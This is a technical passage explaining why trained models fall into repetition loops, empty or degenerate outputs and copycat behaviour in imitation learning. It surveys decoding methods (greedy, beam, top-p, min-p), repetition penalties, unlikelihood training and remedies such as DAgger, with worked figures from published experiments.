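Smaller networks looped again on the shorter paths. A 12-layer model did not loop, while a two-layer model returned from the centre to the start about 10 times per walk and a one-layer model about 53 times. The one-layer model also gave the jump an average probability of 53% at the centre, compared with 30% in the data. The proposition doesn't predict this excess. Pipis and colleagues suggest that small networks overestimate the jump because it is both common and simple to learn.

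### Errors that repeat over time

Loops can also appear when no action is hard to learn. In a second experiment, each training walk followed one of the five paths, picked at random, to its end and returned to the start if the path was wrong. A perfect learner would give each path 20% probability at the centre. The trained model came close, but its small errors tended to favour the same paths on every visit. Its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, and its second choice on 60%. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model was not merely repeating its last action.

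These small errors were enough to cause loops under greedy decoding. The model visited its most frequent path almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. Sampling from its probabilities instead raised accuracy to about 99%. The learned distribution was therefore nearly right, and most of the failures came from always choosing the most probable next step.

The two mechanisms can also combine. In another experiment with ten paths, the right path had a probability of 50% in the data, and four of the wrong ones had 12.5% each. Once the model has tried a wrong path, it can easily identify that path from the record of the walk, and the best estimate of the path's probability is 12.5%. If the model can't tell the other nine apart, they share the remaining 87.5%, or 9.7% each, so greedy decoding returns to the path that just failed. The trained model did loop like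 this, and its greedy accuracy was 15%. Repetition can also reinforce itself, because a model that has seen looping text in training may assign a phrase a higher probability each time it repeats it.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature controls how random sampling is. The decoder divides every logit by a temperature T before applying the softmax, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. For the student with p = 0.3 and n = 5, this gives the following probabilities.

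| Temperature | Right action | Easy action | Four wrong actions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 90.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 14.0% | 30.0% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 22.6% | 61.9% |

A higher temperature lets the model leave the loop, but it doesn't change the ranking of the actions. The probability of the right action stays below one in six, however high the temperature. In practice, high temperatures also make other mistakes more likely, such as steps along edges that don't exist.

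Raising the temperature works well when the learned probabilities are nearly right, but it does not correct them. In a version of the hard walk whose training data included some wrong turns, the model at temperature 1 needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal within its token budget 72% of the time. The OpenThinker3 models stopped looping almost entirely at higher temperatures but still wrote longer answers than their teacher. In the experiment with small correlated errors, however, the model's walks were as short as the teacher's.

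### Adding exploration to the training data

The wrong turns in those training walks were added deliberately. At the centre, the walk now took the right path with probability 0.5, took a wrong one with total probability 0.2, and still jumped back with probability 0.3. A student that can't tell the paths apart should still give each one (0.5 + 0.2)/5 = 14% on its first visit, so the change should not improve its first choice. Greedy accuracy did stay close to zero.

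Adding exploration to the data did help the model recover from a bad choice. In the original data, a walk that jumped back always took the same path again. The trained model did the same, even when that path was wrong, so its accuracy stayed near 20% when it sampled. With exploration in the data, it learned to try other paths, which raised its accuracy to 72% at temperature 1.

Exploration can correct the ranking when the errors are small and correlated. Once the training walk had tried a path, Pipis and colleagues lowered that path's probability by 10 percentage points and divided those points equally among the untried paths. After one failed attempt, the used path had a probability of 10% and each of the other four had 22.5%. This gap was larger than the model's errors. Greedy decoding then reached the goal every time without trying any path twice.

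### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, the model has additional output heads that predict tokens further ahead. With k heads, the loss at position t is

L = −(1/k) Σ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), for m = 1 to k

At the start of a star graph, the second head has to predict the second node without seeing the first. It can't look up the edge that leaves the first node, so it needs information from the goal. Huang and colleagues found that adding a second head raised accuracy on graphs with two five-node paths from 50% to 100% with 500,000 examples. They tested the model with ordinary decoding, one token at a time, so the improvement came from better learned probabilities.

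They prove that, for a simplified two-layer transformer on two three-node paths, the extra head trains the first layer to find the goal, and that the second layer then finds the node before it. They also test trees that branch at every step, where the lookup shortcut doesn't work. On these trees, next-token training does improve with more data, but multi-token training is still better in most settings. This supports Frydenlund's view that blocking the shortcut is only part of the remedy.

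The size of the gain depends on the task. With seven heads, accuracy on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, rose from 10% to 87%, but on the arithmetic game Countdown it rose only from 60% to 65%. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that even four heads failed on a star graph with five paths of length five, but that a model solved it when trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict its own next internal state, and the model solved close to 100% of the star graphs tested. The paper also found that multi-token prediction made next-token predictions worse.

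*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* traces this interference to noise in the gradient. An extra head's gradient, its prediction minus the observed token, splits into two parts:

p − y = (p − q) + (q − y)

Here q is the model's ordinary next-token prediction for the same position, made with the intervening tokens visible. The first part pulls the extra head towards this better-informed prediction, while the second is mostly sampling noise. Removing the second part from the updates to everything below the shared output layer improved next-token prediction at every model size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The benefit for planning should remain on a star graph, where q gives nearly all its probability to the correct node at every step after the first and so nearly equals y.

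Multi-token prediction is already common in large models, including DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, partly because the extra heads also make text generation faster.

### Hiding the earlier answers

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried to remove the shortcut. They replaced the true earlier nodes with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large, already trained on ordinary text, reached 99% accuracy on five paths and 98% on ten. It learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal.

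This corrects the learned probabilities when training succeeds, but training often fails. GPT-2 Large scored 0% on the graph with two paths of length 20, and the models trained from scratch scored 0% on every graph except the smallest, where one of them succeeded. Without the shortcut, most could not even fit the training data. Frydenlund hid or replaced only some of the earlier nodes, which let small models learn the task on small graphs, but this method also became unreliable as the graphs grew.

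Pipis and colleagues propose a more targeted change for distillation, adding brief hints to a teacher's text where the student's loss is high. The proposition shows how much a hint would need to help. At p = 0.3, narrowing five candidates to two would raise the right action's probability from 14% to 35%, above the easy action's 30%.

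## Why the most probable output is often a bad one

In the small-graph experiments, greedy decoding failed even when the learned probabilities were nearly right. Log-likelihood training fits a whole distribution, and the most probable output, called the mode, can look nothing like the outputs the distribution usually produces. A decoder that searches for the mode can therefore produce bad outputs even when the model's probabilities are perfect.

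### The mode and a typical draw

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence (the mode) is 100 heads, but its probability is only 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²³, so in practice we would never see it. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%.

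A model that had learned this coin perfectly would still output 100 heads under greedy decoding. Its loss on that sequence would be 0.51 nats per toss, compared with an average of 0.67 on real sequences. An unusually low loss on an output can therefore indicate a problem. Objectives that reward a model for predictable responses, discussed later, build this preference for probable outputs into training.

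### Why an empty output can win

A text's probability falls as the text gets longer. A 20-token sentence with a probability of 0.7 per token has a total probability of about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the text immediately, the empty output is more probable than this sentence, although it would appear only about once in 1,000 draws. A 10-token sentence with the same probability per token would be much more probable than the empty output, at about 0.028.

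Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed that this happens in real translation systems. Such systems normally used beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most probable partial translations and can miss the most probable complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne built an exact search instead. Because each added token lowers a translation's probability, it could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far.

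One study used exact search, which finds a model's most probable output, to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, exact search scored 2.1, while beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. Beam search's output was usable because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty.

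The most probable output of a general language model can also be empty. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, searched for the exact mode (the single most probable output) of LLaMA-7B, a base model, on 1,000 prompts and found that it was empty for 70.7% of them. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for two versions fine-tuned on complete responses. When LLaMA-7B's mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. Open-ended prompts have many good responses, so each one gets only a small share of the probability.

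### Whether the model or the search is at fault

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which they thought failed to account for whether a translation conveyed the source's content. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, replied that little can be inferred about the rest of the distribution from the most probable translation. They trained systems for six translation directions and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. On held-out data, the empty translation appeared among the samples for 7.2% to 29.1% of sentences, depending on the direction. For those sentences, it appeared about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples.

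Beam search outputs were often rare as well. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, the beam search translation was among the 1,000 samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of test sentences. The samples also matched human translations fairly well in length and word use, while the beam search translations differed from them more.

Yoshida and colleagues show that the mode, or most probable output, can be bad without any modelling error. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely good abstracts, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten equally likely bad outputs instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, and each bad output has a probability of ε/10. The bad outputs become the most probable once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. With only 20 good abstracts, ε would have to exceed one third. A perfectly trained model would reproduce these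 probabilities and therefore have the same mode.

This argument shows that the training objective doesn't produce bad modes by itself, but it doesn't show that real models are free of error. Sampling can also produce bad outputs. If each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of being misspelled, the mode has no misspellings, but a typical sample has ten, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none.

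### Minimum lengths and expected quality

The simplest guardrail against empty outputs is a minimum length. The decoder gives the end-of-text marker a probability of zero until the output is long enough. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many were only slightly over the limit, because shorter outputs still had an advantage.

Another rule, length normalisation, divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. On a subset of the sentences, this raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Forcing the output to match the length of the human translation gave 37.9, but a system in real use has no human translation to take the length from. Yoshida and colleagues also found that, for lengths up to 12 tokens, the most probable outputs of a given length were nearly always fluent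 if that length was sufficient. None of these rules excludes a bad output of normal length, such as a copy of the prompt, which was often LLaMA's mode.

A more general remedy chooses by expected quality instead of probability. This method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, works as follows in Eikema and Aziz's version:

1. Draw S samples y₁, …, y_S from the model.
2. Treat each sample h as a candidate and compute its average similarity to all of them, (1/S) Σ u(yₛ, h), where u is a measure of translation quality.
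3. Output the candidate with the highest average.

An empty translation resembles almost none of the other samples, so it scores badly even when it is the most probable output. With 30 samples, the method averaged a METEOR quality score of 28.8 across the six test sets, compared with 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. It beat beam search on the Nepali and Sinhala pairs (26.0 against 24.3) but did worse on the German ones (34.4 against 37.1). It requires 30 generations and 900 comparisons per sentence, and the result depends on how well u measures quality.

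### Cutting off the tail

Most systems generate open-ended text by sampling. But sampling from the full distribution sometimes draws from its long tail of improbable tokens, which is how nonsense gets into long texts. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, to remove this unreliable tail. At each step, the decoder keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, then rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

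For example, if five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 and the threshold is 0.9, the decoder keeps the first three, which total 0.92, and rescales them to 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. The kept set can contain hundreds of tokens when the model is uncertain and may contain only one when it is confident.

Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The table shows their perplexity figures converted to nats.

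| Text | Average loss per token (nats) | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 0.39 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 3.12 | 0.22% |
| Top-p sampling at 0.95 | 2.57 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced far too predictable text, while full sampling produced text less predictable than human writing and often incoherent. Top-p sampling came close to human text on both measures. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is rarely the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. That may be true, but the coin example shows that typical outputs of any varied source have a higher loss than its most probable output.

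Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a theoretical reason for cutting off the tail of low-probability tokens. They proved that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero true probability. However, this also discards genuine but rare continuations.

Min-p sampling, proposed in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), sets the cutoff as a fraction of the most probable token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff in the example above is 0.05, so the decoder keeps four tokens. The evidence for min-p's advantages is weaker than it first appeared. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) found that the original paper had left out a third of the human ratings it collected, all of them for basic sampling. After the critics raised the issue, the original paper's table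 included these scores, but its conclusions did not change accordingly.

### How repetition feeds itself

Greedy decoding produces loops partly because each repetition makes the next one more probable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this by repeating sentences up to 100 times in the input of a 750-million-parameter model. In the second copy of a sentence, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies before they levelled off. This happened even with sentences made of random words, but the probabilities rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, so its output is especially prone to looping.

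Part of this rise may be justified, because a text that has repeated a line ten times is more likely to be a chorus or a log file than an essay, and such texts tend to keep repeating. But only 0.02% of the sentences in the human text were consecutive repeats, so once a model's own output has started a loop, the context no longer resembles most of the training data. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) observed the same shift in reasoning models, where the entropy of the next-token distribution dropped towards zero as a loop began.

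### When a loop becomes inescapable

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when a model can still leave a loop that has already started. As long as the loop continues, its text is completely determined, so the probability of surviving m more repetitions is a product:

P(survive m more) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

Here Qⱼ is the probability of completing the j-th further repetition, the product of the token probabilities in the repeated passage. If every Qⱼ is 0.999, the loop has a 95% chance of continuing for another 50 repetitions.

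Under pure sampling, no Qⱼ is exactly 1, so there is always some chance of escaping the loop, but truncation can remove that chance. With a threshold of 0.9, top-p sampling keeps only the loop's next token if that token has a probability of at least 0.9, and rescaling then raises its probability to 1. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. For any top-p threshold above one half, a position locks exactly when the loop token's probability reaches the threshold. Under min-p with a ratio of 0.1, it locks when the loop token is more than ten times as probable as the next most probable token, and under greedy decoding, it locks as soon as the loop token is the most probable one. If every position in the passage locks and stays locked, the loop continues until the system's length limit.

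The order in which the decoder applies temperature and top-p also matters. If it applies a temperature of 0.7 before a top-p of 0.9, a raw probability of 0.823 is enough to make a token the only one that can be sampled at that position.

Chen and Wang repeated passages up to 200 times in the inputs of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none under pure sampling.

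Removing truncation alone does not solve the problem. At a temperature of 0.6 with no truncation, 53 of 360 structured outputs from Qwen3-4B looped until the 3,000-token limit, compared with 59 under its default settings. A tiny chance of leaving a loop makes little difference when the number of tokens is limited. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the number of looping outputs to 24. The same change eliminated the loops in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of requested items that the model produced fell from 66% to 47%.

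### Why many repetition penalties fail

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each such token, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for every occurrence. If the penalty on the loop token is d and the top-p threshold is π, the position certainly stays locked when

log(q/(1 − q)) − d ≥ log(π/(1 − π))

where q is the token's probability before the penalty. For π = 0.9, a penalty that can never exceed 1 therefore moves the locking threshold from 0.9 to at most 0.961. Limits of 2 and 3 move it to 0.985 and 0.9945. Self-reinforcement often carries q past these values, so a bounded penalty only delays the lock.

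In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the passages locked. A frequency penalty that counted only the last 64 tokens left at least 56% locked, because the window limits how many times a token can be counted. A frequency penalty over the whole context keeps growing and left none locked at the end. But it also penalises every common word and formatting mark, and even a weak version reduced Llama's share of requested items from 66% to 43%.

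### Penalising the continuation of a repeat

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) describes the DRY penalty, which targets repeated sequences instead of repeated tokens. For each candidate token, the decoder finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the text that also occurred earlier and was followed there by that candidate. If the run has n tokens and n is at least the allowed length a, the decoder subtracts λbⁿ⁻ᵃ from the candidate's logit. With the usual settings (λ = 0.8, b = 1.75, a = 2), the penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and 70 for ten. To protect formatting, matches can't extend across "sequence breakers" such as newlines, colons and quotation marks, and the breakers are never penalized.

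In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY reduced the share of tokens that extended a repeat of four or more tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. An ordinary multiplicative repetition penalty reduced it to 8.3%. A control that altered the logits equally often, but regardless of repeats, left it at 12.1%. Banning all repeated sequences of a given length reduced it to 4.3%, but on a 70-billion-parameter model the ban lowered accuracy by more than ten points on both a general knowledge test and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DRY had no measurable effect on either score.

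Chen and Wang found that this design fails to stop some loops. If a loop's longest run without a breaker has g tokens, the match can never exceed g − 1 tokens, so the penalty is at most λb^(g−1−a). This limit is 4.3 for g = 6 and 13.1 for g = 8. In their tests, 61% of locked passages with g = 6 stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% of those with g = 8. The loops that DRY fails to stop occur mainly in structured data such as JSON records, because such data contains many breakers.

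They also found that DRY lowered mathematical accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Derivations constantly reuse expressions, and DRY penalises the reuse. In one case, Qwen derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. Weidmann and colleagues had tested a much larger model on easier problems and limited DRY to the last 1,024 tokens. Adopting that limit recovered only part of the loss, and Qwen still scored 9.2 points below its default score on MATH-500, a set of harder problems.

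Chen and Wang's remedy penalizes a continuation according to how often it has already occurred. The decoder takes the last 24 tokens, including any breakers, and counts how many times the candidate has already followed the same 24 tokens within a 4,096-token window. Once this count c reaches 2, the decoder penalizes the candidate by 0.8 × 3^(c−2). The penalty starts at 0.8 and rises to 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6, so it soon exceeds the advantage the model gives to continuing the loop. The decoder can use this penalty alongside DRY's or in place of it.

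The table shows loops in 1,800 structured outputs from five models. The last two columns are for Qwen3-4B only.

| Decoding | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit | MATH-500 accuracy | Correct verbatim copying on request, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 126 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 29 |
| DRY and count term | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 18 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 76 |

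The count term alone removed nearly all the endless loops without a clear loss of mathematical accuracy, but it treats repetition that the user wants the same way as a harmful loop. On ten tasks that required copying the same long note into every record, the count term cut Qwen's score from 37.8% to 5.5%, and DRY cut it to zero. On four of the five models, the share of requested items produced was also 4.2 to 6.5 percentage points lower with the count term alone than with DRY, though still higher than with the default.

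### Unlikelihood training

Penalties at decoding leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, changed the loss itself by adding a term that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens:

L = −log p(x) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

Here x is the recorded next token, α sets the strength of the extra term, and the sum runs over negative candidates c. At the token level, the candidates are all the earlier tokens in the context except x. At the sequence level, the model generates a continuation, and the extra term then penalises the tokens in repeated phrases. This version trains on the model's own output, where the loops occur.

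With greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-token sequences in the ordinary model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Token-level training reduced this to 28.3%, and another 1,500 updates that included the sequence-level term reduced it to 5.8%. The loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.04 nats per token. With beam search, human raters preferred the new model's text to the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons. When the ordinary model used top-p sampling, crowdworkers preferred the new model's text 59% of the time, not a statistically significant difference, and a small group of experts preferred it 83% of the time.

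Welleck and colleagues conclude that the likelihood objective itself is at fault. Part of their evidence is that the model's top prediction repeated one of the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word did so only 49% of the time. But this compares the most probable word with a typical draw, and the two rates can differ even if the model is perfect. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a perfect model's top prediction would always be heads.

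The new loss is also no longer proper. Suppose an earlier word is the correct next word with probability r, and that it is the only negative candidate whenever it is not. The average loss is lowest at

p = r / (r + (1 − r)(1 + α))

With α = 1, a word that should recur half the time gets a probability of only one third. This setting also means that when a negative candidate has a probability above one half, the gradient update raises the logits of all the other tokens, including nonsensical ones.

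Xu and colleagues designed a narrower penalty, DITTO, which trains on artificial texts made of one sentence repeated many times. For each token, it uses the loss

−log(1 − |pₙ − λpₙ₋₁|)

where pₙ is the token's probability in the n-th copy and λ is a chosen factor. The loss is lowest when each copy's probability is λ times the previous one's, so λ = 0.5 teaches the model to halve it with every repetition. The researchers alternated this training with ordinary log-likelihood updates, so that the model could still learn to reuse names and set phrases. DITTO reduced repetition without raising the loss on ordinary text.

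## Imitators that copy their last action or believe their own guesses

Robots and driving policies can also get stuck repeating themselves, but for a different reason. An expert's successive motor commands are so alike that a policy can predict the next one very well by repeating the last. Log-likelihood training rewards this copying even if the policy would never start a stopped car when the light turns green. Even a perfect predictor can suffer from another fault, called self-delusion. The people in the training data acted a certain way only when they knew the answer, so a model that acts on a guess then treats its own action as evidence that the guess was right.

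### Why copying has a low loss

For a policy π, the behaviour-cloning loss is the average NLL of the expert's N recorded actions a, each given its observation o:

L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

A single camera image does not show how fast other cars are moving, so engineers often give the policy several recent observations. These also show what the expert was just doing, so the policy can learn to copy the last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* and illustrate it with a car waiting at a red light.

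Suppose a recording lasts 100 steps, and the driver switches once from brake to throttle, when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action is right 99 times. If it gives that action a probability of 99%, its average loss is only

0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.056 nats

If the policy always takes its most probable action, the car never starts. If it samples its actions, the car takes 100 steps on average to start, whatever the colour of the light.

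By comparison, a policy that looks only at the light, reads it correctly 95% of the time and is 95% confident in each reading has a loss of 0.199 nats. That loss is more than three times as high, but this car would usually set off promptly.

A policy that reads the light perfectly has zero loss, so copying is not the optimum here. But a policy that already copies can lower its loss by at most 0.056 nats, and one step in 100 accounts for 82% of that. As in the star graph, the shortcut leaves little signal for learning the harder rule.

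### Better predictions and worse driving

Copying is one form of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on what caused the action. The main example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, and so fail to brake for a pedestrian. The policy drives better with the dashboard covered, even though it has less information.

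To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of policies for five simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, the extra input lowered the loss on held-out demonstrations, but the policy scored fewer points. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989), but when it drove the car, it covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

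Wen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which a history of observations also raised the likelihood of held-out demonstrations but lowered the reward. In their own tests, adding the previous observation improved the average reward in five of six simulated control tasks where a single observation showed joint positions but not velocities. The cloned policies still fell far short of the expert, and on a two-legged walker they earned a reward of 592 compared with the expert's 2,428. In all six tasks, the cloned policies' actions were also easier to predict from the previous nine actions than the expert's were. The walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some policies for another simulated body never started to move.

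Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, identified the inertia problem in a driving simulator. Their policy received the car's speed as an input. Since a stopped car in the data nearly always stays stopped at the next moment, the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They counted the drives that failed because the car stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with more training data. On most of the tests, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving did better than one trained on 100.

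They attributed this partly to a lack of variety in the data, but that cannot be the whole explanation. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) found that in a simulation of robot arms, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations of one task did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same distribution. Making the networks four times larger did not remove the difference, and its cause is still unknown.

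In a recent drone experiment, a policy learned to copy its last command and nearly ignored its camera and goal. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained the policy on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through simulated forests. Its median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of 60 missions. Lee then swapped parts of the input with those from other moments. Replacing the last command changed the policy's output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. The loss was a form of squared error, not an explicit log-likelihood, but copying lowers both.

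### When copying is part of the exact optimum

In the traffic-light example, a policy that reads the light has a lower loss than one that copies its last action, so enough data could in principle favour it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where copying is part of the optimum.

A small network, the residual head, adds a correction to the actions of a large robot policy, the base, which stays unchanged. When the base makes a mistake, a human operator takes over. If the base would have taken action b and the operator chose h, the head learns to output h − b. Including b among the head's inputs seems natural, since b is the action to correct.

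The paper's theorem shows that this turns the problem back into ordinary behaviour cloning. Let s be the rest of the head's input (camera images and joint positions) and Δ(b, s) its output. The head's error is

Δ(b, s) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(b, s)] − h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy f = b + Δ that predicts the operator's whole action. Because the head receives b, it can output Δ = f − b for any policy f, so heads and policies correspond one to one. The two problems therefore have the same minimum loss and matching solutions, for any training set and any loss that depends on this error.

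Suppose the head has learned from the scene that the operator would move a plug 2 mm to the right. If the base moves b mm to the right, the head outputs 2 − b. It adds 7 mm when the base moves 5 mm left (b = −5) and subtracts 2 mm when the base moves 4 mm right. The robot moves 2 mm right either way, so the base no longer has any influence.

More data does not remove the −b term, because it is part of the exact solution. The term would be harmless if the head had learned everything the operator knows. In practice, the head is a small network trained on a few takeovers, and it has to replace a much larger model in the situations where that model failed.

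The remedy is to withhold b from the head and give it only the length of the base's intended step. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a head that received b lowered success to 40.0%, and the gripper often hovered over the target making small adjustments until time ran out. Adding a head that did not receive b raised success to 95.0%. There were few trials, but the differences are large. The base computes b from images and joint positions that the head also sees, so a powerful enough head might reconstruct it. The remedy may therefore depend partly on keeping the head small.

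On a real robot that inserted three kinds of plug into sockets, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the base policy on the same amount of correction data reached 20.0%. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, and the method also includes other changes, such as removing the operator's slower pace from the training labels.

### The case for ordinary covariate shift

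*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that covariate shift, not causation, explains copying. Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs in training and in use, and feedback makes it worse. When a policy brakes by mistake, it then sees "brake" as its previous action, brakes again, and moves further from anything the expert did.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step along the expert's path and never recovers. A mistake at the first of T steps makes all T steps wrong, and a mistake at the last makes only one wrong, so the expected number of wrong steps is about εT²/2. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is about 5. If the policy could recover at once, the expected number would be εT, or 0.1. The general worst-case bound for behaviour cloning also grows with T²ε.

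Their main objection to the causal account is that the earlier experiments had no hidden common cause, because the policy could observe every relevant variable. With unlimited data covering every situation and a model that can represent the expert, maximum likelihood would find the right policy. Copying would then result from limited data or limited models. They also report that plain behaviour cloning does very well on the standard benchmarks when the model is flexible enough, so those benchmarks are too easy to reveal the problem.

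This account fits the traffic light example, where the correct policy has the lowest loss. De Haan and colleagues, who favor the causal account, agree that the failure appears only when the inputs shift. The disagreement matters mostly for the choice of remedy. An engineer who accepts the causal account looks for the inputs that drive the expert's decisions, while one who accepts covariate shift tries to make the training inputs resemble the ones the policy will encounter.

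The requirement that the model can represent the expert is hard to meet. Park and Levine trained policies on an endless stream of new demonstrations. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current state still failed almost completely on two tasks, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once succeeded much more often. The demonstrator followed a plan that the current state did not fully reveal, so no policy that saw only that state could reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly.

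### Querying the expert where the learner goes

The standard remedy for covariate shift is DAgger (dataset aggregation):

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, retrain and repeat.

In the traffic-light example, suppose the copying policy sits at the green light for 50 steps and the expert labels each one "throttle". Copying is now right on only 99 of 150 steps, and its loss at 99% confidence rises from 0.056 to 1.57 nats. Lowering its confidence to 66%, to match its accuracy, would still leave a loss of 0.64 nats, so looking at the light now reduces the loss by much more than before. Spencer and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of training can reduce the error from order T²ε to order Tε.

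In tests by Wen and colleagues, 1,000 expert queries raised the walker's reward from 592 to 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428. Querying the expert does not always work. In Lee's drone experiments, DAgger produced the first successful flights, on 21.1% of missions, but a second round lowered the success rate to 12.8%, and the policies still copied the last command on expert frames.

The expert must also be available during training. People find it hard to say what they would do at each moment while someone else is steering, and letting a poor policy drive is dangerous. A later section covers imitators that query the expert only when they are uncertain.

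A simulator can sometimes help if no expert is available. Spencer and colleagues show that reweighting the existing data can also achieve an error of order Tε if the expert's demonstrations at least occasionally visit every situation the learner will reach. They agree that the learner has to query the expert if the demonstrations never show a recovery.

### Taking the misleading input away

Withholding the copied input is the simplest guardrail, and it worked for the residual head. It failed for the drone because the policy began to copy its measured velocity, which contains nearly the same information. For a car, it would mean withholding the speed, which a driver needs.

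A policy can also rely so heavily on one useful input that it ignores another. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot model without the written instructions for its tasks. The model's success rate across 24 tasks was 44.6%, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with the instructions, because the scenes were similar enough to reveal what to do. The model needs vision, so that input can't simply be removed, but more varied scenes, in which the same view can go with different instructions, would force it to use the instructions.

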